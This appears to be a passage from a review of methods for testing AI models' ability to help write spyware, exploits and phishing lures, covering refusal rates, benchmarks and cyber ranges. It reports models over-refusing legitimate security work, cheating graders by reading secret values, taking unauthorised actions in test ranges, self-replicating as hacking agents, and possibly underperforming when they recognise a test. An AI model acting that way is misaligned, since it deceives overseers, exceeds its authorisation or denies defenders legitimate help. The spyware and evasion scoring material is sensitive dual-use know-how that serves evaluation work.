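Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, later expanded the bank to 6,675 requests from eight sets and replaced four of the five judges. They describe the two panels as having no judge in common, but Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next was on both. Kappa fell to 0.767, which they attribute to a harder mix of requests. The new panel labelled 4,748 requests as code and 1,923 as explanation, and left four undecided. On the 3,133 requests that both panels had labelled, their majority labels matched 94.45% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved 98 requests that the second paper lists as undecided by the original panel, although the first paper reported a majority for every request.

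The match between panels is good evidence that the labels don't depend on one group of models, even though the panels share a judge. It doesn't show that people would choose the same labels. Both panels received the same instructions and the same eight worked examples, and models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. If all five judges misread a certain kind of request in the same way, kappa goes up. Neither paper compares the judges with human labellers. A proper comparison would need several, because people also disagree with each other.

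The high kappa also doesn't measure agreement on whether a model refused, because Young and Moody's judges labelled requests without seeing any answers. None of the thirteen sets in the review reports a Fleiss' kappa for its refusal labels, and neither does the new bank.

### How the sets cover spyware

Spyware is one of the better-covered kinds of malware. Young and Moody count it, together with programs that record keystrokes, among six categories that appear in at least seven of the thirteen sets. The counts are rough because, where a set published no breakdown, they assumed that its requests were spread evenly over its categories.

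The first bank contains 100 requests tagged as spyware, about 6% of the total. With a sample this small, if a model refused 40 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate would run from roughly 30% to 50%. Each record gives the request's source, category and votes, but not the device or the kind of attacker, so a tester interested in phones would have to read all 100 and sort them by hand.

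Only five of the thirteen sets cover the ability to stay on a device after a break-in, and it makes up a small part of each. Yet this is the most important step for an abusive partner, who might ask in everyday words for an app to keep an eye on a relative. Testers concerned with this attacker will probably need to write their own requests.

### Refusal rates of recent models

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports how often models declined to take part when researchers set them up as agents to break into computers and copy themselves. Its figures are some of the clearest for newer models, though the experiment was not designed to measure refusal.

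| Model | Runs | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 56% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 0% |

The refusal rate rose with each newer GPT model in the table, but the Claude rates are too close together to show a steady trend. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in four of 40 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 23%. Even GPT-5.4's 56% refusal rate was only a modest barrier, since the researchers needed an average of about 2.3 runs (82/36) to get one in which the model took part.

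Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Anthropic's own test, scoring 99.78% on clearly harmful requests, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the company's documentation. The gap between 99.78% and 14% comes largely from what the testers asked for. Anthropic's test uses openly harmful requests on many subjects, while an agent in a hacking experiment may take its task for an authorised exercise.

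Anthropic's descriptions of later models are less specific. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool, Claude Code, much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6. In September it described Mythos 5.1's refusal of malicious coding tasks as comparable to that of other recent Claude models. None of these results measures how often a model refuses spyware requests specifically.

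### Refusing legitimate security work

A model that declined everything would score 100% on any set of malicious requests. Careful testers therefore also send legitimate requests that resemble malicious ones and report how many the model declines, a failing researchers call over-refusal. In one group of tests, for example, Sonnet 5 was better than its predecessor at refusing malicious requests but also over-refused more often.

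Over-refusal is a particular problem in security, because a defender who takes spyware apart uses much the same vocabulary as the person who wrote it. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, ranging from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none of those about reading system logs. The researchers' software also counted vague answers as refusals, so a stricter definition would give lower rates.

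Telling the model that the work was authorised did not seem to help. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying that the student was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. Students may have mentioned it mainly when a request looked alarming, so the researchers removed these statements and tried again. The refusal rate on the same tasks dropped to 13.7%. If the researchers reworded only the refused requests, chance explains part of the drop, because some would have succeeded on a second try anyway.

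A newer model reacted similarly in a very small test. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 refused none of five requests involving code with misleading names but no malware. It refused all five when the researchers framed that task as security work.

Even a modest rate of over-refusal can affect many people, because most security questions come from people doing legitimate work. Suppose a service receives 10,000 security questions, of which 100 are malicious. If it refuses 90% of the malicious questions and 12.2% of the others, it turns away 90 malicious questions and about 1,208 legitimate ones. Attackers can avoid these refusals by running an open-weight model without safeguards.

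### Why lures are harder to score

A request for a hidden program that copies someone's messages reveals a lot about its purpose, but an email asking an employee to look at an invoice can be identical whether a supplier or an attacker sends it. An attacker can therefore request the email as ordinary business correspondence, and the model will refuse only if the attacker states a harmful purpose or reveals it in the details.

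Suppose a tester asks for the same business email 100 times and says in 50 of the requests that the aim is to steal a password. The model refuses 48 of those 50 and none of the others, so its overall refusal rate is 48%. The tester could have raised that rate to about 86% by stating the aim in 90 of the requests. Neither figure measures how the model would respond to an attacker who doesn't state the aim.

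The scorer has a similar difficulty. Writing the email is the right response if a supplier asks, so the scorer can't fairly count the 50 answers to requests with no stated aim as failures. The tester could add suspicious details, such as a named target's biography and a request for a persona that person would trust, which is close to what APT42 asked of Gemini. But a salesperson might ask for something similar. Human scorers would probably disagree about many of these cases, and how often they disagree would be worth reporting.

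The thirteen sets in Young and Moody's review offer little help because they test requests for code. Phishing is a well-covered category in the review largely because of Scam2Prompt, a set of 1,559 harmless-looking programming requests. A model fails when the code it writes contains the web address of a known scam. The user is more likely to be a victim than an attacker, and the request contains nothing to refuse.

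### Testing a model or a service

Signs of a phishing campaign may appear only across many requests, such as when one account asks for similar emails to dozens of activists. A model that processes one message at a time will miss this pattern, but the company running the service can look for it. The company may also add a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), filter requests and answers, and screen people who want to open an account.

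Young and Moody ran into one of these layers by accident. While building the larger bank, they used one judge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, through an outside provider. The provider kept rejecting 123 of the 6,675 requests, while harmless messages went through. Young and Moody concluded that a filter had blocked the requests before the model saw them. A tester who counted these errors as refusals would have wrongly attributed them to the model. The blocking was also over-refusal, since the researchers only wanted the model to label the requests.

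The effect of adding a filter depends on how many of the requests it blocks would have been refused by the model anyway. Suppose a model refuses 40% of malicious requests and a filter blocks 50%. If the filter catches everything the model would have refused, the service stops 50%. If there is no overlap, it stops 90%. If the two are independent, it stops 70% (1 − 0.6 × 0.5). Filters and models probably both catch the most blatant requests, so the true figure may well be below 70%, but only a test of the whole service can measure it.

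In a July 2026 comparison by Anthropic, Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the programming interface without a system prompt. The software around a model can also make it less safe. In JAWS-Bench, attacks succeeded about 1.6 times as often when the model worked as a coding agent as when it only answered a request.

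Testers need to choose the version that fits the threat model, such as the consumer app for an abusive partner or a bare open-weight model for a spyware vendor. They also need to record the date and exactly how they accessed the model. Three of the five judges in Young and Moody's larger bank ran on a service that may replace a model without telling its users, so someone repeating the test a month later could be testing a different model.

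## Testing whether a model can write working exploits and spyware

Testers need more than a refusal rate to learn what an attacker would gain from a model that stopped refusing. They reduce the model's safeguards as far as possible, give it a task on an isolated computer and check whether the result works.

Outside researchers often need the developer's permission to test whether a model can write working exploits. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, tested models on 898 exploit-writing tasks through OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for approved security researchers. These programmes switch off the filters around a model but don't remove the refusals it learned in training, and GPT-5.4 still refused 36 times. A tester who counts such refusals as failures will underestimate the model's ability.

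Without OpenAI's default filters, GPT-5.5 wrote 120 working exploits. With the filters on, 88.2% of its attempts ended before it used a tool, and the rest made no progress towards an exploit. Only the first result is relevant to an attacker who can bypass the filters.

### From a crash to a working exploit

Many exploits start from a flaw in how a program handles memory. An input that crashes the program proves that the flaw is real, but a crash only stops the program. To install an implant, attackers have to make the program run code they chose. That usually means reading and changing memory that should be out of reach, while getting past defences such as the random placement of code and data.

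In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) split this path into 16 checks and tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Each model received the source code, a short description of the flaw and the update that fixed it. It had 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Each model tried each flaw three times, and the table counts a flaw if any attempt reached the level.

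| Level reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw, for example with a crash | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Controls some memory inside the engine's own sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Reaches memory outside that sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirects the program | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Runs code of the attacker's choice | 18 | 0 | 0 |

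A benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that stopped at triggering the flaw would have put GPT-5.5 fairly close to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not publicly available at the time. At the last level, GPT-5.5 scored 0 and Mythos Preview scored 18, although GPT-5.5 did run its own code on one flaw when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

Lee and Brumley check what the model achieved rather than relying on its own account. For instance, to prove that an exploit can read forbidden memory, the model has to return a random number that the grading software has just placed there. The exploit has to pass three rounds, each with the memory arranged differently, so one that works only if a memory address happens to be right will usually fail.

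Requiring an exploit to pass all three rounds is a weaker test of reliability than it looks, because a model may submit the same exploit any number of times. An exploit that works half the time has a one in eight chance of passing per submission, but about a 74% chance of passing at least once in ten submissions (1 − 0.875¹⁰). An attacker with one target may get only one try, and a failed exploit can crash the browser and make the target suspicious. To measure reliability, evaluators should run the finished exploit many times on fresh devices.

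Scores on this benchmark have since risen sharply. According to Alex Goryachev, who reports OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and its predecessor scored 78.5%. It is unclear whether these percentages count fully exploited flaws or individual checks, so they can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 18 of 41. Either way, ExploitBench can no longer measure improvement beyond GPT-6 Astra.

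Even a model with a perfect score would not have attacked an up-to-date browser. Lee and Brumley keep V8's defences on, but they run the engine outside the browser, and every flaw in the test already has a fix. A real attacker would also have to escape the browser's sandbox, take control of the operating system and install the implant, preferably through flaws that nobody has fixed.

### What the main benchmarks count as success

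*CyberGym* (2025) tests only the early part of writing an exploit. The model gets a description of a flaw and the program's code, and has to produce an input that reproduces the flaw. The test covers 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. In June 2025 the best combinations of model and tools reproduced about 20% of them, but that figure is now out of date. By May 2026 Wang and colleagues were using Claude Opus 4.6 to produce such inputs when they built some of their own tasks.

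Two older benchmarks, CVE-Bench and BountyBench, have 40 tasks each and concern web applications. CVE-Bench uses publicly catalogued flaws. Lee and Brumley put the best result on it at 13%, which newer models have probably exceeded. BountyBench uses flaws that companies offered rewards for, and it scores finding, exploiting and fixing a flaw as separate tasks. Both benchmarks are more relevant to an attacker who wants to steal records from a website than to one who wants to install an implant on a phone.

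Most of these benchmarks tell the model where the flaw is, or at least what kind of flaw to look for. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to find the flaw as well as reproduce and repair it, using 920 flaws from 139 projects. This suits a threat model in which a spyware vendor needs new zero-days, although turning a reproduced flaw into a working exploit still takes much more work.

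ExploitGym starts by giving the model an input that triggers a software flaw, which is the point where CyberGym stops. The model then has two hours to turn that input into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. To prove that the exploit works, it must retrieve a secret that it can read only by running such code. The tasks cover ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system and controls everything else on the computer. Wang and colleagues first ran all the tasks with standard defences off, then turned the defences on and had each model retry the tasks it had solved.

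| Tasks | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs (520) | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 (185) | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel (193) | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| All (898) | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

Most of the exploits failed once defences were turned on, but some of those failures may be due to chance. A model that solves a task in seven out of ten attempts will fail about 30% of repeats even if nothing has changed. Rerunning the solved tasks with the defences still off would have shown how large this effect was. Mythos Preview leads on V8, and GPT-5.5 leads on the kernel with or without defences. This difference would matter to someone building an exploit chain, but it is not visible in a single total.

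*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) covers both the Linux and Windows kernels, whereas ExploitGym has no Windows tasks. Each task specifies a flaw and one building block of an exploit that the model has to achieve, such as defeating the random placement of the kernel in memory. Software checks whether the model succeeded. A pass is therefore weaker evidence that a model can write a working exploit than a pass on ExploitGym, where the model has to finish the exploit.

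Mythos Preview's results on V8 illustrate how much a benchmark's design affects the score. With defences on, the model exploited 18 of 41 flaws (44%) in ExploitBench but only 17 of 185 (9%) in ExploitGym. For ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley gave the model the fix, which points straight to the faulty code, and counted the best of three runs. For ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues withheld the fix and allowed one attempt. They also included many flaws found by automated testing, some of which may be impossible to exploit. Neither result measures the share of all browser flaws that the model can exploit.

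Whether a test gives the model the fix for a vulnerability should depend on the threat model, since an attacker who works from published updates has the fix and a spyware vendor looking for a zero-day does not.

### Attacks on whole networks

An exploit is one step in an attack. To test whether a model can carry out many steps in a row, evaluators use a cyber range, an isolated network of computers built for practising or testing attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a range that simulates a company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete them.

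In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 11% to 60% for three successes and 31% to 83% for six.

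The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a range that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Models completed The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, before they completed Cooling Tower, so the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty.

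Both ranges start after the attacker has got into the network, so they don't test delivery. AISI added in July that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalised for setting off alerts. A noisy attacker would therefore score the same as a careful one, even though stealth is crucial for watching a person or an organisation for months.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of completed runs as 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which is enough to rule out luck. These results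 also mean that Zero Energy, like ExploitBench, is already too easy to rank the strongest models.

The models had to take control of the Windows computers in the fictional company's research division. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models did their own security research and built or repaired the tools they needed, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

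Several conditions made the task easier than a real break-in. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no passwords. The computers ran automated protection, but nobody was watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' defences for technical reasons. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations depend on. GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the same conditions, so the models can still be compared, but their absolute scores are weak evidence of how they would perform against a well-defended company.

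### How far the tests cover phones

None of these tests involved attacking a phone. Wang and colleagues list iOS and Android among the systems that ExploitGym leaves out, and AISI's ranges simulate company and industrial networks. But phones contain the messages, location data and microphones that spyware buyers most often want to access.

Some of the results apply to phones. Android is built on the Linux kernel, and Chrome on Android uses V8, so a model that can exploit both on a computer has much of the knowledge needed to exploit an Android phone. But phones use different processors and have additional protections, and an exploit written for one kernel version often fails on another. The results apply even less to iPhones, whose Safari browser and kernel come from Apple.

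Combining separate scores to estimate a chain's success rate is also risky. With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 9.2% of the V8 flaws in ExploitGym and 1.6% of the kernel flaws. Multiplying these gives about 0.14%, the chance that the model would exploit both a randomly chosen V8 flaw and a randomly chosen kernel flaw. But an attacker doesn't choose at random, and needs only one working exploit for each link, as long as the same phone has all the flaws. On the other hand, someone still has to join the links, and neither score covers escaping the browser's sandbox.

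The most relevant evidence comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security company that tested the model together with OpenAI. Its FrontierCyber suite uses current hardware and software, including mobile devices, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest group, Elite.

GPT-6 Astra found a zero-day on an up-to-date mobile device. The flaw let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. Spyware could use this to tamper with evidence, but the attacker would first need an app on the phone, and the owner or someone holding the phone would have to let it read messages. The finding therefore doesn't show that the model could infect a phone remotely.

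The model also found a zero-day in a common browser's JavaScript engine and wrote an exploit for it. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox for this challenge, so a complete attack would have needed another exploit to escape the sandbox. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

Irregular gives one total for all kinds of target, so its scores don't show how well a model does on phones. Its difficulty labels are also only a rough guide, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. More useful results would include how many phones each model tried to break into, which software versions the phones ran, and how far each attempt got without the owner doing anything.

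### Scoring an implant

Copying messages, reporting a location and sending files to a server are ordinary programming tasks. Companies use remote-management software for this on employees' phones, and parents use similar apps to track their children. Any competent coding model will therefore score highly on a test that measures only whether it can write an app with these functions, and it will probably refuse few of the requests. Spyware differs from these apps in that its user hides it from the device's owner.

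RedCode, like the other twelve sets in Young and Moody's review, tests whether a model refuses, so it doesn't measure whether the model can write working exploits or spyware. A model that complies may still produce an implant that stops working when the phone restarts.

A better test runs the program on the evaluator's own phones, which hold invented messages, photos and location data. Because the evaluator knows what is on each phone, they can count how much of it reaches a server on the isolated network. The test needs three scores. The first covers function, such as whether the program installs, keeps running for a week and survives a restart. The second covers data collection, measured as the share of planted items that arrive complete. The third covers concealment, which the evaluator can measure by having security products and people who know the phone look for signs of the program.

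Suppose a model writes three programs, and the evaluator tests them with 100 planted items and ten different checks for hidden software.

| Invented program | Runs after a restart | Planted items received | Checks that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 96 | 9 of 10 |
| B | Yes | 40 | 2 of 10 |
| C | No | 0 | 0 of 10 |

Program A does roughly what a parental-control app does. Program B is the most dangerous for someone whose partner has access to their phone, although it misses more than half of the data. Program C has a perfect concealment score because it does nothing. Averaging the three scores would hide these differences, so an evaluator should report each score separately and count a program as spyware only if it meets a minimum on all three.

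The results also need a comparison, such as an ordinary parental-control app put through the same test. The app will probably collect nearly everything and fail most of the concealment checks. If a model's program does no better, the model has given an abusive partner very little, since anyone can install the app. A program that collects as much data and stays hidden would help an abusive partner more than the app does.

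When a test models a beginner, who can't repair a program that fails to install, testers should score the code without fixing it. A hack-for-hire firm can fix the code, but its clients would care about flaws like those that let WithSecure watch GreyVibe through its LegionRelay implant. A security specialist could test for such flaws by trying to break into the program's control system, and a program can fail that test even when it works on the phone.

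### Scoring evasion

The simplest measure of evasion is a scan score. The tester submits a file to many security products and calculates the share that flag it. If 60 of 70 products flag a known piece of malware and 51 flag a rewritten version, the detection rate falls from 86% to 73%.

*LLMalMorph* (2025) used this method to test whether a language model could disguise existing malware. The researchers took ten samples of Windows malware and had an open-source model rewrite parts of the code in six different ways. Of the 618 resulting variants, 449 (73%) had a lower detection rate on VirusTotal than the original. The average reduction, relative to each sample's starting rate, was 31% for one simple sample and between 10% and 15% for three more complex ones. If 60 products flag a sample, a 15% reduction means that 51 still flag it.

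A low scan score is weak evidence on its own because broken code also goes undetected. If a model deletes the part of a program that steals files, security products may correctly stop flagging it. The researchers therefore checked whether variants still did what the original did. In four samples, at least 66% of the variants that evaded detection also kept their function. Multiplying this by the 73% of variants with lower detection would not give a meaningful figure, because the two percentages describe different groups of variants.

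An evaluator wants to know what share of all attempts produce a working program that escapes detection. Suppose a model rewrites a sample 100 times. Thirty versions don't compile, meaning the computer can't turn them into a program. Of the 70 that do, 50 go undetected, and 33 of those 50 still work. A tester who counts undetected programs among those that compile will report 71%, but only 33% of attempts produced something useful to an attacker.

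When a variant in *LLMalMorph* failed to compile, one of the researchers, who had experience with malware, corrected the code by hand. The researcher kept these corrections to a minimum, but the results still reflect a model working with an expert. A low-skill group might have had to discard some of those variants.

The products on VirusTotal mostly examine a file without running it. To see what the file does, a tester can run it in a sandbox, a closed test computer that records every action, and check whether security software recognises the behaviour. A rewritten program that looks new and still copies the same files may pass a scan but be caught by its behaviour. If a program does nothing in the sandbox, the tester should also run it on an ordinary test device, because it may be broken or may have been written to do nothing while observed.

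Security products change too, so a detection rate holds only for the day of the test. Public scanning services may share samples with security companies, which can then update their products to recognise the model's output. The tester therefore needs to record the date and product versions. It also helps to have the model rewrite a harmless program in the same way. If many products flag the harmless version, they are probably reacting to the code's unusual style rather than its purpose.

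Irregular's evasion results suggest that models may improve at some steps of an attack without improving at others. On Irregular's smaller, well-defined tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. The suite has only 22 challenges across three areas, so the evasion scores are based on only a few. Even so, they are a reason not to predict how well a model hides an implant from how well it writes exploits.

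### Getting the model's best performance

All these scores depend on elicitation. A model that fails a test may only have needed another attempt, a better tool or more time.

Allowing repeated attempts raises a model's ability score, just as it raises the chance that the model will comply at least once with a request it might refuse. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has a 66% chance of at least one success in three (1 − 0.7³). The best of several runs is the fairer measure for an attacker who can practise on their own copy of the software, but the single-run rate matters more for an attack on a live system, where a failure may warn the target.

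The limit on time or text has an even larger effect on long tasks. AISI used to cap its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. The old cap would have stopped that run after about 3% of its tokens, and the model would have appeared unable to do the task.

More time doesn't help every model, though. When Wang and colleagues raised the time limit from two hours to six, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. A short limit therefore understates the gap between strong and weak models.

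Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of hours because models run at different speeds, and a capable model can look slow when its provider is busy. They recorded the cost separately. Mythos Preview's runs cost $204 on average, so its 123 runs cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it fully exploited. That is far less than the price of a Chrome exploit, but Mythos Preview did not have to find an unfixed flaw or escape the browser's sandbox.

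Testers also have to decide what happens when a model gives up. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, and often stopped because it had judged the flaw impossible to exploit. An attacker could tell it to keep going. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) studies this problem on ExploitBench by changing the rule for ending a run. For example, a run may end when the model says it has finished or can't get any further, or the model may have to continue.

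Lee and Brumley tried automatic reminders that urged models to submit what they had or carry on, and the effect varied by model. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained some control of memory on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8, partly because technical errors ended more of its runs. Mythos Preview's complete exploits fell from 18 to 16. Using the same instructions for every model may therefore favour those that respond well to them. Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview slightly different instructions from the other models, which makes its lead a little harder to interpret.

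A model's results also depend on the tools it is given. GPT-5.5 produced its only complete exploit on ExploitBench with Codex, which also reduced the average cost of a run from $51 to $10. An expert can help still more by noticing that the model has misunderstood a flaw or is repeating a failed idea, so OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with expert-led tests when it assessed GPT-6 Astra. AISI did not have a human guide the models it tested on Zero Energy, and according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), it wants the results read as "a floor, not a ceiling".

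A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do, so a success is useful evidence even if better elicitation would get more out of the model. A failure is reasonable evidence against a danger only if the tester tried at least as hard as the attacker in the threat model would. Matching a spyware vendor's effort takes specialists, good tools and a budget of many thousands of dollars, while a chat window and a few evenings may be enough to match an abusive partner's.

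### Models that cheat or recognise a test

Better elicitation also gives a model more chances to pass without doing the task. In early versions of ExploitBench, a model could cheat by reading the grader's secret values from the disk or by making the program exit in a way that looked like a crash. Lee and Brumley closed both routes. They also run each submission on clean copies of the software that the model can't change, and use a separate program to search the records of every run for signs of tampering.

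Successes are harder to count when the model exploits a different flaw from the one in the task. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 captured the secret in 210 tasks but used a different flaw in 90 of them. Mythos Preview did the same in 69 of 226. An attacker would consider these runs complete successes, even though they don't show that the model can exploit a given flaw. In some of them, the model had searched for a new flaw by itself. Wang and colleagues reported both numbers, so they didn't have to choose one way of counting.

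The researchers used language models as judges to tell the two kinds of success apart. On 58 runs that human experts had labelled, a judge based on GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, while one based on Claude Opus 4.6 made two, both times accepting an exploit of the wrong flaw. Both judges assessed most models' runs, but only the Claude judge assessed Mythos Preview's. If it wrongly accepted two of every 28 exploits of the wrong flaw, as in the sample, Mythos Preview's 157 successes would fall to about 152, though this estimate rests on only two errors.

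A model may also reproduce an exploit from its training data. This is hard to rule out for flaws that have been public for years. Challenges that require finding a previously unknown flaw, as FrontierCyber's can, avoid this problem because no answer has been published. But if every model fails such a challenge, the tester can't be sure it had a solution.

Models sometimes act outside the task. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 range runs in July 2026, and in September AISI described GPT-6 Astra carrying out unauthorised attacks in simulations. To score such a run, the evaluator has to work out whether the model could have finished without the forbidden step. If that isn't clear, the safest course is to report the run separately and repeat it after closing the gap that allowed the step.

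A model that recognises a test may score higher or lower than it otherwise would. If it takes the task for an authorised exercise, it may help more readily than it would help a stranger. It may also do worse on purpose, for example if it has learned that a high score leads to restrictions. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks when it believes they are real and 30% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test half the time, it will score 45%, well below the 60% an attacker would get.

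To find out whether a model performs differently when it recognises a test, testers can prepare two versions of each task that differ only in how realistic they look, with the same flaw, tools and budget, and assign them at random. Any difference in scores then measures the effect of appearances. If the scores don't differ, the model may have recognised both versions as tests, so the result is reassuring only when the realistic version would also fool a security specialist. This method is better than comparing runs in which the model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't, because artificial-looking tasks may be easier or harder than realistic ones, and a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

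## Testing lures without sending them

A lure works only if a person believes it, so software alone can't confirm that it works, as it can for an exploit. The most direct test is to send lures to people who don't expect them, which deceives them and requires ethics approval. Evaluators often start with cheaper tests that don't deceive anyone. A language model can play the recipient, a judge model or a filter can score the text, or people can rate messages they know belong to a study. Simulated recipients give the weakest evidence, because a model decides whether the attack succeeded. Testers can at least check a judge model's labels against human ones. Ratings from people come closest to showing how real recipients would respond.

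### Simulated victims

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta tested its Llama 3 models on simulated victims. A language model first invents a target with a job, interests, a home region and a cultural background. The model under test then plays the attacker, and another model plays the target. Over several messages, the attacker tries to win the target's trust and get them to do something harmful, for example install malware or reveal details of their employer's security. Wan and colleagues used versions of Llama 3 without safety training, so that refusals wouldn't hide the models' ability.

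A judge model scored 250 conversations for each of five models. Four people, who didn't know which model had produced which conversation, also rated ten conversations per model from 1 (repetitive and unconvincing) to 5 (highly convincing). Their average ratings were 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo, 2.62 for Llama 3 405B and 1.53 for Mixtral 8x22B. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

The judge's scores correlated strongly with the human scores (r = 0.89). Correlation only measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it would have been just as high if the judge had scored every conversation one point too high. Both sets of scores also measure how persuasive the attacker seemed, not whether a real person would have opened the file.

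Meta kept the phishing test in CyberSecEval 4. Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4*, an adaptation for AISI's testing software, has 100 cases and by default ends each conversation after five turns. Its judge gives separate scores from 0 to 5 for persuasion, rapport and argument. Testers can choose different models as victim and judge, although GPT-4.1 played both roles in the run Inspect Evals published in April 2026.

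To save money, that run used only three cases per model. GPT-5.4 mini had the highest average persuasion score, 3.9, but never got the victim to comply. GPT-5 mini had the lowest, 1.9, and succeeded once. Three cases are far too few to rank models, but these results are a good reason to report persuasion and success separately. The software also recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read the judge's answer, a fault the maintainers fixed ten days later. With three cases, one false zero cuts a model's average by about a third.

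Some newer simulations check what the victim does. PhishSim, cited in *AgentPhishing* (2026), verifies whether the simulated victim submitted a password. This shows whether the attack succeeded in the simulation, but the victim is still a model standing in for a person. *AgentPhishing* itself tests AI agents that handle email. Those agents are the real targets, so the results apply more directly.

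### When a model tries to persuade itself

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's phishing test, in which Llama 3 70B played both the victim and the judge. It judged 24% of its own attempts successful, but only 14% of those by the larger Llama 3 405B. Arguments in a model's own style may be unusually effective on it, which would explain why the smaller model did better. Llama 3 405B may also have been worse at the task, and a test with a single victim can't distinguish these explanations.

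Using several victims helps. In this invented example, each figure is the share of conversations in which the attacker succeeded:

| Attacker | Victim played by A | Victim played by B | Victim played by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 14% | 16% |
| Model B | 20% | 34% | 21% |

Model B is a better attacker than Model A when the victim is a third model, C. A tester who used only Model A as the victim would conclude the opposite.

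Testers can also vary the simulated victims. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) describes earlier research that gave GPT-4 different personality traits and had it react to phishing emails. A model told to be trusting may not react as a trusting person would, and testers can check this only by comparing its reactions with those of real people.

### Judge models and filters

Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, had five models write 17,916 phishing emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people. They sent none of them. Three judge models decided whether each email had eight properties, and no model judged its own emails. The judges also scored 3,937 real phishing emails from an industry database on seven of the properties. Four of the results were:

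| Property | Model-written emails (range across five models) | Real phishing emails |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 99.98–100% | 51.0% |
| Persuasive | 78.5–99.7% | 32.7% |
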